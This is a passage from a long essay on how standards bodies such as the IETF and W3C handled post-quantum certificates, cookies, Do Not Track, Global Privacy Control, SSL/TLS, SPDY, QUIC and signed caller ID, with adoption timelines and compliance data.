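Engineers have responded by changing how certificates work. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an issuer signs a whole batch of certificates once, and browsers fetch the signed summaries in advance. A website then sends one signature, one public key and a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* describes this exchange as smaller than today's. A browser without up-to-date summaries gets a longer version. The IETF is still drafting the specification.

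Replacing certificates also involves more parties than changing encryption did, because issuers, browsers, site owners and their suppliers all have to change. Sites must also keep the old certificates for browsers that can't read the new ones, and while they do, an attacker can try to push a connection back to the old method. Cloudflare expected the migration to take "years, not months". In April 2026 it set itself a 2029 target, after researchers sharply cut their estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break elliptic curves. A US executive order also set a migration deadline of 2030, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

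Deadlines moved again in December 2026. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster, ahead of a 1 January deadline in its own requirements (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The same day, eight companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, backed a faster move to NIST's standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027.

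Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the reason in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's new standards rest on different mathematics without those weaknesses. Both companies moved their own migration forward from several years out to the first half of 2027. NIST had started early because of quantum computers, and its standards were ready when AI systems found a different kind of weakness.

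The certificates are not ready. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issued 54.4% of public website certificates in the first quarter of 2026, planned to start a test service in late 2026 and be ready for general use in 2027, according to *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026). GeekRadar reported that Cloudflare aims to be able to issue its own by the end of March 2027, but needs approval under Chrome's post-quantum programme before that browser will trust them. At the IETF's usual pace, the first of these certificates will probably be in use before the specification becomes an RFC.

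## Cookies and Do Not Track

Browser makers and certificate issuers want post-quantum certificates to work, so they will follow a standard even if it arrives late. Limits on online tracking are harder to introduce, because the companies that must observe them lose money by doing so. The IETF tried in 1997 to restrict tracking through cookies, and the W3C tried from 2011 to give users a way to refuse tracking, but both attempts failed. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better since 2020 with the support of California law.

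### How a cookie follows a user

A web server handles each request with no memory of earlier ones, which makes it hard to run an online shop with a basket. Netscape solved this at a customer's request by having the server send the browser a short piece of text, the cookie, which the browser returns with every later request to that server. Lou Montulli of Netscape wrote the specification, and the company released it in the first public version of its Navigator browser in September 1994. David Kristol, the Bell Labs engineer who led the IETF's work on cookies, gives this history in *HTTP Cookies* (2001).

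A browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it. Tracking across sites is possible because one page can include parts from several servers.

1. A reader opens a newspaper's page. The page contains an advertisement, which the browser fetches from an advertising network's server.
2. The network sends the image with a cookie containing an identifier, say 7314.
3. The reader later visits a shoe shop that uses the same network. The browser fetches another advertisement and returns the cookie, usually with the address of the page the reader is on.
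4. The network now knows that browser 7314 read the article and then looked at shoes.

This is a third-party cookie, because it comes from neither the reader nor the site the reader chose to visit. The network doesn't know the reader's name, but can learn it if the reader buys something from a shop that shares customer details.

### The IETF's rule for browsers

Discussion of a standard began on a web developers' mailing list in April 1995. By December there were three proposals, and the chair of the IETF's HTTP working group asked the people behind them to form a sub-group and agree on one. The sub-group grew to eight members, including Montulli. Kristol's simpler proposal seemed to have some support on the mailing list, but Netscape's browser was already in wide use, so the group soon decided to tighten Netscape's design rather than replace it.

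In February 1996 Koen Holtman, a Dutch member of the sub-group, persuaded the others that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles of people's browsing. The sub-group barely knew that advertising networks existed. DoubleClick, which soon became one of the largest, had incorporated only that January.

The result was RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), published in February 1997. It called a request "unverifiable" if the user had no chance to see beforehand where it would go, as when a browser fetches an image automatically. Browsers were not to accept or send cookies in such requests unless the server belonged to the site the user was visiting. They could offer a setting to override the rule, as long as it was off by default.

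The advertising networks protested as soon as the RFC appeared. They had not known the IETF was writing a standard, and Kristol concedes that the group was perhaps remiss not to tell them. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that blocking by default was basically the same as a ban, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Kristol replies that the rule threatened one business model, not advertising itself, since networks could still show ads without knowing who was looking.

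Browser makers left third-party cookies on by default. This did not surprise Kristol, because Netscape and Microsoft gave their browsers away and sold server software to customers who wanted targeted advertising. Netscape added a setting to refuse third-party cookies, but few people changed such settings. One company counted over a billion page views and found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies.

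RFC 2109 also had a technical fault. The sub-group added new fields to Netscape's cookie, assuming that older browsers would ignore them. Navigator took the first unfamiliar field as the cookie's name and value, as the sub-group expected, but Internet Explorer took the last one and sent back the wrong data. Internet Explorer's market share was 20–30% and growing, so the IETF had to revise the standard.

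The revision, RFC 2965, took until October 2000. It avoided the fault by putting new cookies in separate headers, but sites had to send both kinds until most browsers supported the new one. Sites gained nothing from this, so browser makers had little reason to support the new headers. The IETF's steering group also held the text for two years while it waited for separate guidelines on the proper use of cookies. Jeff Hodges, who later chaired another IETF group on cookies, passed on a colleague's recollection that only Opera ever implemented RFC 2965.

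### The standard that described what browsers did

That later group started in December 2009. According to its charter, in IETF's *Concluded WG HTTP State Management Mechanism (httpstate)*, browser makers had never fully implemented the earlier standards, and the group could not add anything "not already in common use". In April 2011 it produced RFC 6265, *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, in which Barth (2011) described cookies "as they are actually used on the Internet". He called third-party cookies particularly worrisome but left each browser maker to choose its own policy on them.

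| | RFC 2109 | RFC 6265 |
|---|---|---|
| First deployment | September 1994 | September 1994 |
| Start of formal work | December 1995 | December 2009 |
| Publication | February 1997 | April 2011 |
| Response lag | 1 year 3 months | 15 years 3 months |
| Drafting time | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Total lag | 2 years 5 months | 16 years 7 months |

The 15-year response lag is somewhat misleading, since the IETF worked on cookies for five of those years. But browser makers followed neither of its earlier standards, so the wait for an adopted standard was still more than 16 years. RFC 6265 was quick to write and easy to adopt because it required almost nothing of browser makers. A successor was also uncontroversial, according to the steering group, the IESG (2025), which approved the text in December 2025.

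RFC 2109 was not slow either. It took a year to go from its first public draft, in February 1996, to publication, which is about the median Huitema found for 1998.

### Do Not Track

RFC 2109 had asked browser makers to refuse cookies, while Do Not Track asked sites and networks to stop tracking people who sent them a signal. The browser added this signal, the single line "DNT: 1", to each request. It was a preference signal that recipients could ignore, like the robots.txt file a site uses to ask crawlers to stay out.

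In 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype of Do Not Track as an add-on for the Firefox browser. Firefox and Internet Explorer supported the signal by March 2011, Apple's Safari by April, and Google's Chrome in November 2012. The W3C formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011, a response lag of about two years from the prototype and six months from the first support in mainstream browsers. Six months is very quick, but tracking was by then some 15 years old.

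The group argued for years about what recipients should stop doing. Privacy advocates wanted them to stop collecting data about people across sites, while the advertising industry mainly offered to stop using it to target advertisements. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) defined tracking as collecting data on a user's activity across "multiple distinct contexts", or using such data outside the context it came from. A context meant the sites of one owner, so a newspaper could still record what its own visitors read. The rules on how recipients had to comply were left to a companion text, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019). Four of its five listed editors had left by 2014, two from Google and two from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

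A second dispute concerned the default setting. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that a signal nobody had chosen expressed no preference, and Yahoo said it would ignore Microsoft's. Roy Fielding, an editor of the W3C text, changed the standard configuration of Apache, the most widely used web server, to discard Internet Explorer 10's signal. The W3C's final text adopted the advertisers' position. It required browsers to leave the preference unset until the user made a choice, except where choosing the browser itself implied one, as with a product sold for privacy.

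Microsoft's decision gave the advertisers a reason to leave, but it was probably not the main cause of the failure, since they still did not honour the signal after Microsoft dropped its default in 2015. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main body on the issue, withdrew from the group in September 2013, around the time co-chair Peter Swire left, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*.

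Google did not honour Do Not Track either, although Chrome offered the setting. It ignored the setting both on its own sites and in services that other sites use, such as Google Analytics. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) quotes a Chrome help page on which Google admitted this.

The broadest measurement is in *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (Libert, 2018). In October 2017 Libert scanned a million popular sites and extracted the privacy policies of 207,000. Only 8% of the policies contained the phrase "do not track". In a hand-checked sample of policies that discussed the signal, 77% refused to honour it and 23% promised to, so about 2% of the 207,000 policies promised to honour it. Among 25 large data collectors, nine mentioned the signal and two partly respected it.

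*Whose Hands Are in the Finnish Cookie Jar?* (2018) compared the third-party cookies that Finnish sites set with the Do Not Track signal on and off, and found no noteworthy difference. Some sites set more cookies when the signal was on. One data company's cookie recorded the value "DNT2" for users who had sent the signal.

The W3C closed the group in January 2019, after seven years and four months, without a Recommendation. In its notice, it cited insufficient deployment. An earlier draft had blamed W3C members for not wanting to implement the standard, and Wendy Seltzer of the W3C suggested that the sites were the unwilling ones. The final wording named browsers, third parties and "the ecosystem at large".

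### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control works almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding the header "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed it in 2020 with a group that included The New York Times, Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to *Technical Report* (2025), a study of Google's Privacy Sandbox.

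Global Privacy Control launched in October 2020, and its designers could write the signal to fit an existing legal duty. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since that January, gives residents a right to stop businesses selling their personal information. From August, the state's regulations required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request. California's 2013 law on Do Not Track had required sites only to disclose how they responded to it.

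In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case California brought over the Global Privacy Control signal. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, the settlement established that ignoring the signal breaks the law. Colorado imposed a similar requirement in 2024, and by November 2025 the signal was binding in at least four states. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that ignored it, according to the law firm FKKS's *Joint state action raises stakes for global privacy control compliance* (2025). Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*.

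Compliance is still poor. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly visited 11,708 sites and looked for four technical markers, such as a particular cookie, that record whether a site has opted a visitor out. About a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had at least one marker. In December 2023, 44% of those sites with markers opted visitors out on every marker they used. The share was 43% in February 2024 and 45% that April. The method therefore confirmed compliance at only about 15% of the sites that appeared to sell or share data, and it could not measure compliance at sites without markers.

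For a 2026 audit of tracking companies, webXray, a firm headed by Tim Libert, visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address with the signal switched on. CalMatters (2026) reported that tracking continued in 86% of cases for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Google said the audit misunderstood its products. Microsoft said some of its cookies were necessary for operations and that it did opt users out of sharing for personalised advertising. The percentages probably overstate the violations, because a cookie alone doesn't prove that anyone sold or shared data. Meta's result is harder to explain this way, since its tracking code reportedly never checked for the signal.

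*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) describes compliance as improving "steadily, albeit slowly". Zimmeck, a co-author, helped create the signal and worked on the 11,708-site study, so the optimism comes from an interested party.

### Law or speed

Kochar and colleagues attribute the failure of Do Not Track to a lack of enforcement, and its history mostly supports them. Any site could have honoured the signal in 2011, years before the W3C finished debating it, and unwilling companies would have ignored the standard even if it had come sooner. Global Privacy Control became binding in California before any standards body had approved it.

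The comparison is imperfect because Do Not Track asked companies to stop tracking, whereas Global Privacy Control asks them not to sell or share data, which costs them less. The measurements also differ, since Libert counted promises in privacy policies and Hausladen and colleagues checked what sites recorded. Even so, about 2% of sites promised to respect Do Not Track, while at least 15% of sites that appeared to sell data acted on Global Privacy Control. The difference is large enough that the legal duty very likely explains much of it.

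The case for speed is stronger for cookies, and Kristol makes it. The text of RFC 2109 was essentially complete by July 1996, but the IETF took another seven months to approve and publish it. In the 14 months from the sub-group's start to publication, Internet Explorer became a serious rival, online shops invested in software that used Netscape's cookies, and advertising networks became common. An earlier RFC would have met weaker opposition. But Netscape had a representative in the sub-group from the beginning and still left third-party cookies on by default, and its paying customers would have wanted advertising whenever the rule appeared. I think an earlier RFC would have had only a small chance of changing the default, and most of that chance had gone by the time anyone noticed the problem.

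A law alone is not enough. In October 1995, before the sub-group had met, the European Union adopted a directive on personal data that required informed consent. Kristol thought it appeared to make third-party cookies of this kind illegal in Europe, but the networks still grew. California's rule worked better because it required companies to honor a specific signal, which an official could test from an ordinary browser, and because the state fined companies.

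A law is not always necessary. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and Safari blocked all third-party cookies in 2020, so both browsers eventually did roughly what RFC 2109 had specified. Neither browser's maker depends on selling targeted advertisements. Google, which does, announced in 2020 that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies but had abandoned the plan by 2025. A browser maker can block cookies without the advertiser's agreement, whereas a preference signal works only if the company that loses by it cooperates. Blocking also has limits because, as Barth pointed out, two cooperating sites can pass an identifier in a web address without using cookies.

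From January 2027, California will require every browser to offer a setting for an opt-out signal such as Global Privacy Control. In a survey reported in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn it on. But Merriman estimated in 1997 that 99% of people never change a default, and the share of Californians who turn the signal on will probably be much closer to the 1% his estimate implies than to 94%.

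## Company protocols that became standards: SSL, SPDY and QUIC

Netscape ignored the IETF's rules for cookies, but in the same years it let the IETF turn SSL, its protocol for encrypting the connection between a browser and a website, into TLS. Google later handed the IETF SPDY, which became HTTP/2, and QUIC, which carries HTTP/3. All three protocols had many users before the IETF published its versions. Those versions didn't work with the originals, but browser makers and websites switched to them anyway.

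| | SSL to TLS 1.0 | SPDY to HTTP/2 | QUIC to RFC 9000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment | March 1995 | November 2009 | June 2013 |
| Start of formal work | May 1996 | November 2012 | October 2016 |
| Publication | January 1999 | May 2015 | May 2021 |
| Response lag | 1 year 2 months | 3 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Drafting time | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 6 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Total lag | 3 years 10 months | 5 years 6 months | 7 years 11 months |

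The IETF chartered new working groups for TLS and QUIC. HTTP/2 went to the existing HTTP group, so its formal work starts with that group's first draft. For Google's protocols, first deployment means the first public release, when hardly anyone used them. SPDY reached ordinary users with Chrome 6 in September 2010, and QUIC reached a tiny fraction of them in early 2014. Counting from those dates would cut 10 months from SPDY's total and a little less from QUIC's.

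### SSL and TLS

Early web pages crossed the network as plain text, so anyone along the way could read a customer's card number. Columbia University's *TLS* slides argue that the best protection would have been a digital signature on each purchase, which would also have given the shop proof of the order. But that required certificates tied to customers' credit cards, and Netscape wasn't a bank. It encrypted the connection instead, which meant changing only the browser and server software.

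Netscape assigned SSL to an engineer, Kipp Hickman, who had a working design three months later, according to Feisty Duck's *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*. The first version the public used, SSL 2.0, shipped with Navigator 1.1 in March 1995. It had flaws, and Microsoft responded with its own revision, PCT, which only Microsoft's browser and server supported. O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol* says PCT annoyed the rest of the industry, which accused Microsoft of having no interest in working with standards bodies. Netscape released SSL 3.0 in 1996. The IETF's working group gave the two rivals a neutral place to agree on one protocol.

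The first draft of TLS was, in its own words, "strictly based on" SSL 3.0. The final text, *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999), differed fairly little from SSL 3.0. The main improvement was HMAC, a stronger way of computing the check value that reveals whether someone has altered a message. O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities* also lists a slightly different set of encryption methods among the changes. Dierks and Allen called the differences "not dramatic", but they were large enough that a program that supported only SSL could not communicate with one that supported only TLS.

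Few programs supported only SSL 3.0 or only TLS, because browsers and operating systems supported both. A browser's opening message gave the highest version it could use, and the server answered with the highest version that both supported. If a new browser visited an online shop in 2000 and the shop's server supported only SSL 3.0, the two would use SSL 3.0. Once the shop upgraded its server to support TLS, the next visit would use TLS, and the customer would notice nothing.

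This made it easy to add a new version but gave nobody a reason to remove the old one. Some faulty servers also dropped the connection when offered an unfamiliar version number, so browsers were designed to retry with an older version. In 2014 an attack called POODLE exploited these retries. An attacker interrupted connections until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, then used a weakness in SSL 3.0 to recover secrets such as login cookies. According to Entrust's *SSL vs. TLS* (2019), POODLE and a second attack in 2016, DROWN, ended browser support for SSL. By then TLS had been a standard for more than 15 years. The IETF declared TLS 1.0 obsolete in January 2021, according to the document history in its *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*.

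### SPDY and HTTP/2

A web page often consists of dozens of files, such as images and scripts. Under HTTP/1.1, the 1999 version, a connection in practice delivers one file at a time, so a slow file delays those behind it. Browsers got around this by opening several connections at once, which wasted time and capacity. SPDY let one connection carry pieces of many files mixed together, a technique called multiplexing. It also let the browser mark some files as more urgent, and it compressed the headers, the lines of information sent with each request, which repeat much of the same text from one request to the next.

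Google reported pages loading up to 60% faster with SPDY in early tests in 2009, according to CIO's *Google Chrome embraces the faster, more secure next-gen HTTP 2.0 standard* (2015). Google then built SPDY into Chrome and its own servers, and other browsers and large sites adopted it too.

In 2012 the IETF's HTTP group asked for proposals for a new version of HTTP and chose SPDY as the starting point, and its first draft was more or less a copy. The most important change after that was to header compression. Compression shortens text by replacing repeated strings, and in 2012 researchers demonstrated an attack named CRIME that exploits this to steal secrets from an encrypted connection. The attacker makes the victim's browser send requests that contain a guess at the secret. When part of the guess matches, the compressed message is slightly shorter, and the attacker can see its length despite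 the encryption. Repeating this reveals the secret one character at a time. SPDY's compression was vulnerable, so the IETF designed a replacement, HPACK, which encodes each header separately so that a partly correct guess saves no space.

The IETF also replaced NPN, Google's method for choosing a protocol, in which the server listed the protocols it supported and the browser chose one. In the IETF's method, ALPN, the browser sends its list in the opening message of the encrypted connection and the server chooses, which adds no trips across the network.

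On 9 February 2015, Google announced in *Hello HTTP/2, Goodbye SPDY* (Chromium Blog, 2015) that it would drop SPDY. Nine days later, *HTTP/2 and HPACK Protocol Specs Formally Approved by the IETF* (Android Police, 2015) reported the steering group's approval. After a year, HTTP/2 carried more than 25% of the files Chrome fetched and SPDY less than 5% (Béky, *Transitioning from SPDY to HTTP/2*, 2016). Google removed SPDY in Chrome 51, about a year after the HTTP/2 RFC was published. Servers that supported only SPDY and HTTP/1.1 went back to HTTP/1.1, so their pages loaded more slowly but still worked.

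### QUIC

Lost packets still cause delays in HTTP/2 because it runs over TCP, which delivers data strictly in order. If a packet from one image goes missing, TCP holds back everything that arrives after it, including complete pieces of other files. QUIC keeps each file in a separate stream, so a lost packet delays only the file it belongs to.

QUIC also starts faster. In 2017 a browser typically needed one round trip to the server to set up TCP and two more for TLS before it could request a page. If each round trip took 100 milliseconds, the browser waited 300 milliseconds. QUIC combines both steps into one round trip, and a browser that has visited the server before can usually send its request immediately. Langley, Riddoch and colleagues (2017) found in *The QUIC Transport Protocol* that about 88% of desktop connections for Google searches started without this wait.

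The QUIC team built a new protocol instead of improving TCP because TCP was built into equipment that Google did not control. TCP software is part of the operating system, and many users run old versions. Firewalls and other devices along the route inspect TCP packets and often block anything unfamiliar. Langley and colleagues wrote that even simple changes to TCP could take a decade or more to spread. The team put QUIC inside the browser, where Google could update it within weeks, and sent its packets over UDP, a basic protocol that most networks already let through. They also encrypted most of each packet so that network devices could not come to depend on its contents.

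Network devices came to depend on the part of QUIC that was not encrypted. In October 2016 Google changed a single bit in that part. One brand of firewall had used the bit to recognise QUIC, and after the change it let the first packets through and blocked the others. Users behind it had previously fallen back to TCP, but now their connections stalled, and Google had to undo the change until the vendor issued a fix.

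Google added QUIC to Chrome in June 2013 and turned it on for almost all users by January 2017. By then QUIC carried more than 30% of the data Google sent out, and Google estimated that this was 7% of all internet traffic. Those figures imply that Google supplied a little over a fifth of the internet's traffic, so QUIC's share was due in large part to Google's size. On average, QUIC made searches 8.0% faster on desktop computers and 3.6% faster on phones, and it cut the time YouTube viewers spent waiting for stalled videos by 18.0% on desktop computers and 15.3% on phones.

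Google took QUIC to the IETF in 2015, and the working group started in October 2016. It made more changes than the earlier groups had:

- It replaced Google's own encryption handshake with TLS 1.3, the new version of TLS, which had partly taken its fast start from QUIC.
- It split one large protocol into a general transport and a separate specification for web traffic, HTTP/3, so that other applications could use QUIC too.
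- It encrypted more of the packet header, including the packet number, which Google's version had left visible.

The standardized version of QUIC was incompatible with Google's. The IETF's steering group approved the transport protocol first, and HTTP/3 followed as an RFC in June 2022, nine years after QUIC's first release.

Google spent those years adjusting its own version to follow the drafts. In October 2020 Chrome began moving users to draft 29 of the IETF version, but it continued to support Google's version to give servers time to change, according to Chromium Blog's *Chrome is deploying HTTP/3 and IETF QUIC* (2020). Drafts 30 and 31 contained no incompatible changes, so Google kept the draft 29 label in Chrome and asked server operators to do the same until the RFCs were final. The IETF could still have changed the design, but each incompatible change would have required Google and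 its partners to update again.

### Who uses HTTP/3 now

HTTP/3 is available on many websites, but its share of traffic has stopped growing. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of HTTP/3 for websites* puts it at 39.5% of websites in 2026. The Internet Society's *New Web Protocol Reaches Milestone* reported 24.5% when the standard came out and predicted that HTTP/3 would very quickly become the dominant way to carry web traffic. *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), an analysis of Cloudflare's data, found that HTTP/3 carried 20.2% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, down from 23.0% a year earlier, while HTTP/2 carried 52.5% and the versions from the 1990s carried 27.4%.

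Bots explain much of the decline. Cloudflare found that search engine and social media crawlers mostly don't use HTTP/3, and bots rose from 30.1% of requests to 35.5% over the same year. If no bot used HTTP/3 and human visitors used it as often as before, the growth in bot traffic would have cut HTTP/3's share to about 21.2%, which accounts for more than half of the fall.

Speed probably matters as well. The same analysis cites a 2024 study in which QUIC delivered up to 45% less data per second than HTTP/2 on connections faster than 500 megabits per second. Langley and colleagues had noticed the problem on fast connections in 2017, when QUIC also needed about twice as much processing on Google's servers as TCP with TLS. These results give a company with fast links between its own machines little reason to switch.

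Adoption also depends heavily on a few suppliers. In March 2026, 88.8% of sites behind Cloudflare offered HTTP/3, compared with 31.3% behind Amazon's CloudFront and 22.6% behind Fastly, according to W3Techs' *Usage of HTTP/3 as site element broken down by reverse proxy services* (2026).

### Version negotiation as a way out of entrenchment

SSL, SPDY and QUIC all passed at least the second test of entrenchment, since online shops relied on SSL and Google's main products relied on SPDY and QUIC. They failed the third because their main users agreed to change.

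One reason is that a few companies controlled both ends of the connection. Netscape made browsers and servers, and so did Microsoft. Google runs some of the world's busiest sites and makes Chrome, which sent two-thirds of the requests that Cloudflare received in 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). When Google's engineers found a security bug in QUIC in December 2015, they turned it off on every Google server, fixed Chrome, and turned QUIC back on as the updates went out. An ordinary website would have had to wait for other companies to act.

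The other reason is that QUIC needed more elaborate negotiation than TLS, because a browser can't tell in advance whether a server supports QUIC or whether the network will block it.

1. The browser first connects over TCP. The server's reply includes a line announcing that it also accepts QUIC.
2. On a later request the browser tries QUIC and holds back the TCP attempt by up to 300 milliseconds. It uses whichever connects first.
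3. The first QUIC packet names a version. If the server doesn't support it, the server replies with a list of the versions it does support, and the browser tries again.

If a browser guesses the wrong version, connecting takes an extra round trip, so a server that falls behind the browsers becomes slower, which gives its owner a reason to update. The browser and server also use the requested version and the server's list of versions to calculate the encryption keys. If an attacker changes either to force an older version, the keys don't match and the connection fails. SSL 3.0 lacked reliable protection against this, as the POODLE attack showed.

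Cookies had no version negotiation, so Internet Explorer could misread the IETF's new ones. With negotiation, the first company to adopt a new version loses nothing if nobody else supports it yet. Chrome and Cloudflare relied on negotiation when they replaced draft post-quantum key exchange with the final version.

But negotiation works only between parties that take part, and firewalls don't report which versions they accept. TCP stayed entrenched for that reason, and QUIC got around it without changing it. Someone must also be willing to switch off the old version. Google could retire SPDY a year after the RFC because Chrome was the main program using it, while no single company could retire SSL. Early versions of MCP and A2A, two protocols for AI agents that began at Anthropic and Google, may also be hard to retire if many companies build on them.

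Technical control doesn't help when the companies that have it don't want the change. SSL, SPDY and QUIC made websites faster or safer, and Google had found that people searched less when results were slower. Browser makers had the same control over cookies, but most of them left tracking on.

### How much the IETF contributed

A sceptic could say that in these cases the IETF approved a design one firm was already using, so they are poor evidence that a standards body can change a widely used practice.

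The IETF largely kept SSL's design and made small changes, some of them improvements and some for show. In an account copied at dotat.at, Tim Dierks, who co-wrote the standard, recalled the rivalry between Netscape and Microsoft as vicious. Dierks has said that the group altered SSL 3.0 and renamed it TLS partly so that the IETF would not seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's protocol. The work still took two years and eight months, far longer than was usual at the time, so a long drafting time is weak evidence that a committee rewrote the protocol it was given.

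The objection is about half right for SPDY. Multiplexing and priorities came from Google, and even Microsoft's rival proposal in 2012 borrowed from SPDY. But HPACK fixed a security flaw, and Google might have kept a quick patch instead if it alone had to approve the design.

It is weakest for QUIC. As Langley and colleagues expected, the IETF kept the core design of separate streams, a fast start and the use of UDP. But it replaced the encryption handshake and hid more from devices along the route. The IETF version was also faster than Google's own, according to Chromium Blog's *Making Chrome QUICer* (2024), and Chrome's developers had good reason to notice if it had been worse.

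Because it started from a working product, the IETF also avoided some of the arguments that sank OSI. Google had tried adding spare data to QUIC so that a browser could rebuild lost packets. Tests on live traffic showed no benefit for searches and more stalling in videos, so Google removed the feature in early 2016, before the working group existed. A committee with only a written design could have argued about that for years. The drawback is that Google had also decided what QUIC was for. It tested the design on its own searches and videos, and the IETF inherited a protocol that suits a phone on a weak connection better than two servers joined by a fast cable.

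## Signed caller ID against spoofed phone calls

QUIC got past old network equipment by hiding most of its contents. Telephone carriers couldn't do the same when they tried to stop callers from faking their numbers, because a call may cross several companies' networks, and older networks can't carry proof of who is calling. The IETF published its main standard for signing calls in 2018, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required large carriers to use it from June 2021. Americans still receive billions of robocalls (automated calls) every month.

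### Why faking a number became easy

On the old telephone network, a few carriers passed callers' numbers to each other and trusted that they were right. Regulators knew every carrier and could punish one that lied. Internet calling ended this arrangement. Its main protocol, the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), lets whoever starts a call fill in the caller's number. Companies anywhere in the world could also act as carriers, and some ignored abuse or willingly served the abusers, according to Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig (2014), in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements*.

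Some callers fake a number to pass as someone else, such as a bank. Others want to stay anonymous, and a telemarketer who keeps changing numbers is hard to block or trace. Showing a different number can also be legitimate, as when a doctor calling from a mobile phone wants patients to see the surgery's number. The network therefore needed a way to check whether a caller had the right to use a number.

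The IETF had already specified a signature for SIP calls in *SIP Identity* (Peterson and Jennings, 2006), but few companies deployed it. In its later *WG Action* notice for a new group, the IETF gave several reasons: people had not seen the problem as critical, nobody had a technical means of proving authority over a phone number, and many calls did not travel over SIP all the way.

By 2013 people did see it as critical. The mailing list received more than 500 messages in the month before the BoF, according to *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited BoF Results in Motivated Working Group* (Johnston, 2013). The STIR working group had its charter by 30 August, according to the IETF proceedings, and planned to submit its signing method that November. But the RFC, *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (IETF, 2018), came out on 14 February 2018. Drafting took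 four years and five months, more than a year longer than Huitema's median for 2018.

The response lag is harder to measure. The IETF's notice described the problem as growing over the previous decade, which suggests that it began around 2003 and that the lag was about ten years. Counting the 2006 standard as the response would cut the lag to about three years or less, but carriers never adopted that standard.

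### How a carrier signs a call

STIR defines the signature. Two industry bodies, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions and the SIP Forum, wrote SHAKEN, a profile that specifies how carriers use it. The industry set up a governing authority, STI-GA, in 2018 to make policy for the system, according to the authority's own *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026). A carrier must get a token proving it may take part, then exchange the token for a digital certificate from one of 11 approved issuers.

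Suppose a pharmacy calls a customer, and both use internet-based carriers.

1. The pharmacy's carrier decides how much it knows about the caller and chooses a level of attestation: A, B or C.
2. It writes a short record containing the calling number, the number called, the time and the level, and signs the record with its private key.
3. It puts the signed record into the SIP message that sets up the call, along with the web address of its certificate.
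4. Carriers along the route pass the message on.
5. The customer's carrier fetches the certificate and checks that it came from an approved issuer. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, then compares the numbers and the time with the call it has received.

If everything matches, nobody has changed the number since the first carrier signed. The customer's carrier can mark the call as verified or pass the result to software that blocks and labels suspicious calls.

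Level A means that the carrier knows the customer and knows that they may use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but can't confirm that they may use the number. At level C, which is common for calls from abroad, it knows only where the call entered its network. All three levels depend on the carrier's honesty, as *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out. A call's signature, like a media file's, proves who vouched for the contents but not that they are true.

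The signature also gets lost when a call crosses older parts of the network, which use a different signalling system with no place for the signed record. The equipment at the border drops the record when it translates the SIP message. If the call later returns to an internet network, the next carrier receives the number without the record. That carrier can sign the call again, but usually only at level C, because it knows only who handed the call over.

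The IETF had ruled out changes to the old circuits when it chartered the group. It planned a second method, to follow the main one, for calls that cross them. In this "out-of-band" method, which *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) examines, the first carrier sends the record separately over the internet and the last carrier collects it there. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* proposes a method without signatures, in which the receiving side sends a challenge to the number the caller claims and waits for the right answer. The FCC told carriers with old equipment to upgrade it or help develop a solution, but by 2023 it had not specified a solution.

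### From standard to legal duty

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in 2019 to combat robocalls, required "the speedy implementation" of caller ID signing, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). The FCC then set a June 2021 deadline for the internet-based parts of carriers' networks and gave small carriers longer. Canada's deadline was 30 November 2021, according to *Robocalls* (2026), a comparison of spam calls across countries.

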